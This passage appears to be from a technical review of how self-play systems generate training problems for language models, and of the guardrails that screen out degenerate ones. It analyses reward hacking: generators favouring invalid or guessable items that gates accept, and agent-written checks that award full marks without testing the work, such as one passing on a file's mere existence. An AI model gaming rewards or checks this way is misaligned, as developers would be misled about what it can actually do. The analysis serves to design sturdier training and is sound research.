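Hard problems aren't necessarily useful, so Singla and colleagues also tried using them to tune a solver. They tested ten SCIP settings on generated max-cut problems and applied the best one to 40 auction problems from an existing collection. SCIP solved 35 of them within ten seconds, compared with 14 under its default settings. Tuning directly on the existing collection led to the same setting. The test was small, and they trained each version of the generator only once, but few of the systems covered here have been tried on a practical job outside model training.

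### Checks that test nothing

The checking program can be degenerate even when the task is sound. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,112 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task has an instruction, a starting state and a program that checks the final state and scores it. The task generator gets no reward for difficulty, but AI agents write the checking programs, and a carelessly written one can award full marks without testing the work.

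Wang and colleagues found that when one agent both prepares the solution and writes the check, the check tends to repeat the steps of the preparation instead of testing whether the task is complete. They therefore split the work between two agents. The first builds the starting state and a correctly finished state. The second writes the check from the task description, and can inspect both states but not the scripts that produced them. The check must score the starting state 0 and the finished state 1.

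That test alone would accept some inadequate checks. If the task is to save a chart in a new file, a check that only looks for the file scores both states correctly, but an agent could later get full marks by saving an empty file. A separate scan rejects code that gives marks just because a file exists, or that reports success without checking the result, for example by setting a variable called "chart_verified" to true.

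A panel of language models then rejected about 3,100 of the tasks that passed, and trial runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the removal of another 1,278. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks can still get through. They don't report a version without the separation or the scan, so it is unknown how many empty checks each one stopped.

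## What guardrails let through and what they cost

Each guardrail checks a different property of a problem, so it can stop some degenerate problems but will miss others. The table groups the guardrails by how they act.

| Guardrail | Can stop | Can't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: rejects an item outright | Faults that its check recognises | Other faults, and valid but useless items | Sound items rejected by mistake |
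| Quality score: raises or lowers the reward | Irrelevant or bloated items that the rubric covers | Tricks the rubric doesn't mention | A judgement for every item |
| Difficulty band: keeps middling pass rates | Unsolvable and trivial items | Guessable and ambiguous items | The hardest sound items |
| Length or format limit | Runaway length, missing questions | Contrived items within the limit | Sound problems that take long to state |
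| Repetition penalty | Near-copies | Old problems in new words, and original nonsense | Pressure to be odd |
| Anchoring to a document, fact or known problem | Questions about things that don't exist | Ambiguity, trivia and copying | A narrower range of problems |

### When breaking a problem pays

Suppose a generator earns 1 − p for an item that passes a gate and nothing for one that fails. If the gate accepts valid items with probability a, a valid item earns a(1 − p) on average. An invalid item that the solver never gets right earns 1 whenever it passes, so its average reward is f, the gate's acceptance rate for that kind of item. The invalid kind therefore pays more whenever

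f > a(1 − p).

Suppose a generator's reward for an accepted item is one minus the item's pass rate, and a gate accepts 95% of valid items and 25% of one kind of invalid item. An invalid item with a pass rate of 0 then has an expected reward of 0.25. That is more than the expected reward for a valid item with a pass rate of 0.8 (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19), but less than for one with a pass rate of 0.5 (0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475). Valid and invalid items have the same expected reward when the valid item's pass rate is about 0.74.

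Whether a gate is strict enough therefore depends partly on how hard the generator's valid problems are. If the solver improves faster than the generator, p rises and the right-hand side falls, so the same gate that worked at the start of training can become too lenient later.

A low average error rate offers little protection. Imagine that a developer tests a gate on 1,000 invalid items:

| Fault | Items | Accepted | f |
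|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 900 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Contradictory conditions | 80 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Subtle error in the reference solution | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 |

An item with a subtle error earns 0.60, more than a valid item with a pass rate of 0.4 earns. The average of 2.5% may therefore not be safe, even though it is far below 0.19.

Training then makes the kind of item with the highest reward more common. In a simple model, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of item by e raised to the power of its reward. Suppose one item in 1,000 has a subtle error and the rest are valid items with a reward of 0.19. The faulty items make up 6% of the output after ten rounds and 78% after twenty. By then, nearly all the invalid items are of the kind that the gate usually accepts, so its average error rate on invalid items has risen from 2.5% to almost 60%, even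 though the gate has not changed.

One remedy is to penalize rejected items, as Absolute Zero does by giving −1 to programs that fail its checks. With that penalty, the invalid item with f = 0.25 scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, while the valid item with a pass rate of 0.8 still scores 0.14. An invalid item would now need f above 0.57 to score higher than the valid one. The subtle errors in the table, with f = 0.60, would still score higher.

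The penalty also discourages hard problems if the gate is worse at recognising valid ones, which is likely when the verifier is a language model that has to follow the solution. Suppose the gate accepts only half of the valid items with a pass rate of 0.1. Without a penalty, these items earn 0.45 on average, slightly less than the 0.475 for items of medium difficulty. With the penalty they earn −0.05, so the generator would get more reward from writing easy problems.

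In *RISE*, the system that writes questions about images, the supervisor caught about 90% of the bad items, as judged by another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, but about 30% of the items it rejected were sound. If half of all items were bad, the supervisor would discard nearly 40% of the good ones. The developers accept this because they can generate plenty of candidates and think bad training data does more harm than losing good items.

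### How much noise training can tolerate

Some research on ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that a fairly poor verifier is good enough. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python exercises and deliberately corrupted the test results. For each group of attempts at an exercise, there was a fixed probability that they would swap every pass and fail in the group. When that probability was 20% or less, the model's late-training score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with clean results. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially.

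Swapping all the results in a group reverses the direction of the update. If this happens with probability ε, the average update before the training algorithm limits its size is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, or 60% of it at 20% noise. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold, since at 20% noise their 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, do derive a threshold. They define

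J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. In a mathematical model, wrong answers die out whenever J is above 0, and noise affects only how long this takes. When J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same reversal at J = 0.

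Neither result covers a generator, because both studies take the problems as given. Plesner and colleagues also introduced fresh errors each round, so an exercise graded wrongly in one round would probably be graded correctly in the next. But a wrong answer key rejects every correct answer in every round and accepts any answer that happens to match it, so J is negative for that problem however good the grading is elsewhere. A generator rewarded for low pass rates will also write more problems like it.

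In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on problems with wrong answers that stayed the same throughout training. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Earlier work had found much less harm from training on only wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work's dataset were right. They also checked 600 examples from a dataset about writing database queries and corrected the 62% that had errors. Training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set.

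Plesner and colleagues saw a loss of 0.6 points at 10% noise, so the two sides barely disagree at that level. They disagree mostly about heavier and more systematic errors, and Zhu and Kang's experiments on those are closer to what a generator produces. Plesner and colleagues' tests with model judges point the same way. A solver trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871. One trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's scores for it kept rising. Plesner and colleagues ran each test only once.

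Averages can also hide where the errors are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies test suites that sometimes pass incorrect programs. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, training did not make such programs more common overall. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on tasks that could have been identified in advance. With a fixed set of tasks, that concentration limits the damage, but a generator could write more of the affected tasks.

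### Adding quality or multiplying by it

RISE uses its supervisor's verdict in the generator's reward as well as in a gate. Its reward is

R = d + 0.2v + 0.2b.

Here d measures difficulty and is the smaller of c and 1 − c, where c is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. So d can't exceed 0.5. The supervisor sets v to 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one. The bonus b, between 0 and 1, encourages questions about skills the generator has been neglecting. Malformed output earns −1.

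The table compares this sum with a product, leaving out the bonus:

| Question | d | v | d + 0.2v | d × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, answers split 5–5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Valid, eight of ten answers agree | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Valid, six of ten answers agree | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When the reward terms are added, the invalid question scores higher than the easier valid one, because its extra difficulty adds more than the 0.2 it loses for being invalid. Multiplying the terms gives the invalid question a score of zero. A larger weight on v would also fix the ranking. With a weight above 0.5, or above 0.7 if the bonus is included, any valid question would score higher than any invalid one.

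A generator rewarded for d can easily produce such questions. Without controls on quality and variety, RISE's generator drifted towards asking for estimates of quantities that can't be determined from a single photograph. The solver's guesses vary, and the difficulty term rewards that variation.

Removing the supervisor seriously harmed the weaker of the two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of items that were valid and correctly labelled fell below 10%, and the model's average benchmark score dropped from 50.4 after 20 training steps to 44.9 after 60, lower than before training. With the supervisor, it reached 51.7. Without the supervisor, about 30% of the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B's items were still good, and the model still improved, though by about a point less than with the full system. These tests don't compare addition with multiplication. RISE also has a gate that keeps questions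 the supervisor rejects out of the solver's training, and this gate may explain most of the difference.

Multiplication has drawbacks too. When the supervisor wrongly rejects a sound question, multiplication removes the whole reward, while RISE's sum removes only 0.2. If most of a generator's early questions are invalid, most of its rewards are zero, so it has little to learn from. Multiplying by a graded score, like the Guide's, also cancels an item's reward only when the score is zero.

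Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, subtract penalties instead. Their system handles open-ended tasks as well as ones with definite answers, so a judge model scores the solver's responses between 0 and 1. The generator receives

R = max(0, 1 − s − r),

where s is the average score and r is a penalty for resembling other tasks in the batch. If the output fails a format check, the reward is −1 − r.

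The format check only verifies that there is a well-formed task between the required tags. If a generator asks a nonsense question, such as why Tuesday is heavier than seven, and the responses score 0.1 on average, it earns 0.9 before the repetition penalty. A sensible task with an average score of 0.6 earns 0.4. The repetition penalty is unlikely to reduce the reward for the nonsense question, since the question is unlikely to resemble neighbouring tasks, and nothing else in the formula would reduce it.

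Later steps in J-Zero provide some protection. It trains the solver on the tasks whose responses vary most in score, which would exclude a question that makes every response equally bad. It also retrains the judge in each round, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. Chu and colleagues report that the solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with declined after two. The flaw in the reward therefore did not stop the solver from improving in their experiments, though a generator could still waste much of its effort on tasks that are never used to train the solver.

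### What a difficulty band selects

A difficulty band needs no judge, but it can favour guesswork over difficulty. Take R-Zero's band of three to seven matching answers in ten, but with a fixed answer key for each item:

| Item | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| Sound, solver succeeds 10% of the time | 7% |
| Four options, arbitrary key | 47% |
| Two options, arbitrary key | 89% |

The band discards most of the hard, sound problems and keeps most of the problems that can only be answered by guessing. Widening it would keep more of the hard problems but wouldn't remove the ones that depend on guessing.

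Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, checked the questions that passed such a band in a version of R-Zero that used the generator's own answers as labels. After five rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, only 510 of about 8,000 questions fell within the band. GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 of the 510 well posed, but only 163 of the 510 had correct answers. So at least 87% of the wrong answers belonged to questions judged well posed. In this variant, wrong labels seem to have been a bigger problem than badly posed questions, although GPT-4.1-mini is a small model and may miss ambiguities.

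Length and format limits are even less selective. They stop endless output and output that contains no question, but a generator can still fill the allowed length with clutter, as the unguided theorem generator did. A tighter length limit would catch more of this clutter but would also reject sound problems that need a long description.

### Repetition that the penalty misses

A generator can also write sound problems that are all alike. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but repetition actually rose.

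The repetition penalty has two gaps. It covers only the current batch, so the generator can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so it can miss two versions of the same problem. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles share few phrases, but the same pair of equations solves both.

R-Diverse therefore compares methods of solution. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and a second model converts the program into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. R-Diverse stores the vectors from earlier rounds and adds the penalty

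0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, n − 0.25),

where m is the new question's similarity to its closest match in the store and n is its average similarity to everything there. A question with m = 0.9 and n = 0.35 loses 0.25. That is half of the largest possible difficulty reward, which in this system is 0.5.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse averaged 52.6% on seven maths benchmarks after five rounds, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. Some of that lead came from the extra rounds, since R-Diverse averaged 50.7% after three. With the 8B model, the lead over R-Zero was 0.7 points after three rounds and 1.8 after five. R-Diverse also mixes old questions into the solver's training, which may explain part of the gain.

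Dineen and colleagues restrict which words the generator can use and leave its reward unchanged. For each batch, they block a random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary, except the tokens it needs for formatting. A stock phrase that works in one batch will probably contain a blocked token in the next, so the generator can't settle on a few templates.

Without this, their generator got stuck almost at once. Between the first and second rounds, the average agreement among the 8B solver's answers jumped from 0.71 to 0.92, which means most questions had become too easy. Two measures of repetition stayed flat throughout and gave no warning. Average scores on six maths benchmarks after five rounds were:

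| Vocabulary blocked | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| None | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary helped the 8B model by 4.4 points and hurt the 4B model by 1.8, apparently because only the 8B model gained enough questions with correct answers to offset the added errors. Its questions within the band rose from 510 to 1,408. The share with correct answers fell from 32% to 23%, but their number doubled from 163 to 325. With the 4B model, the number of questions with correct answers fell slightly, from 275 to 269, while the number with wrong answers rose from 671 to 953.

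To test whether the variety itself was useful, Dineen and colleagues took the last round's questions from the 8B runs and kept only those whose answers GPT-5 mini reproduced, which left between 20% and 31% of each set. A fresh 4B model averaged 41.3% after training on the more varied set and 38.2% after training on the ordinary one. The questions written with a restricted vocabulary were much longer, so a guardrail against repetition may encourage padding.

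### Anchoring to documents and facts

A generator without source material can easily write questions with false premises. Search Self-Play, a system for training models to answer questions by searching, gives its generator an answer and has it write a matching question. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reproduction in which only 8.3% of the early questions passed the system's validity check. At that rate, half of all groups of eight questions would contain no valid questions.

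Wu and colleagues give the generator a chain of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as Einstein → ETH Zurich → Zurich → Switzerland → Bern. The generator turns the chain into a question whose answer is the last item. Its reward is still 1 − p, given only for questions that pass the check. One 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 44.9 to 49.4. Part of this gain may come from another change, which gives the solver partial credit for mentioning the intermediate facts. Using the same answers without the chains slightly lowered the scores of the two models tested, so the choice of answers doesn't explain the gain.

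A question built from a chain of true facts can still have more than one correct answer. Suppose the generator asks for the capital of a country where Einstein was a professor, with Bern as the intended answer. Berlin and Prague also fit, since he taught in both cities. A verifier that looks only for evidence supporting Bern will find it and pass the question.

*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) anchors questions to web pages. The generator reads a page and writes a question with an answer, so the answer comes from the page rather than the solver's votes. The solver has to answer without seeing the page. With this training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.1% on tests of maths and general reasoning, compared with 40.6% for R-Zero and 41.8% for SPICE, a similar system that uses a fixed collection of documents. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SPICE did slightly better, at 25.2% to WIST's 24.5%.

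Generating problems from documents can produce other kinds of degenerate items. The document may be wrong, the question may make sense only to someone who has read the document, or it may ask for an unimportant detail, as some of Autodata's questions about research papers did. Anchoring to a known problem avoids most of these faults but can lead to copying, as happened with CompassPlay.

### Problems that nobody solves

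A developer can investigate why problems went unsolved instead of discarding them all. An unsolved problem may be difficult, or it may be underspecified, broken or wrongly graded. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a large language model trained for coding and other multi-step work, describes filters for broken rewards, underspecified tasks, answers that a model can guess and attempts that succeed through a shortcut.

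An easy first check is to run the reference solution through the grader. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. If it passes, the solution and the grader may still share a mistake, especially when the same model wrote both. When several strong solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key, that suggests the key is wrong, while a split between two answers suggests the question can be read two ways.

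A developer can also give the solver the first few steps of the reference solution. If the solver then succeeds, the task was probably just hard. But if the reference solution is wrong, its first steps may lead the solver to the same wrong answer, so this test works only if the developer has already confirmed the solution another way.

More attempts can help distinguish tasks the solver rarely gets right from those it never does. If the solver gets a task right 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. 10,000 unsolved tasks would take three million attempts. Beam's reinforcement learning used more than 100 million over four weeks, so a large laboratory could run that many. A lucky guess would also count as a success, so someone would still have to read the answers.
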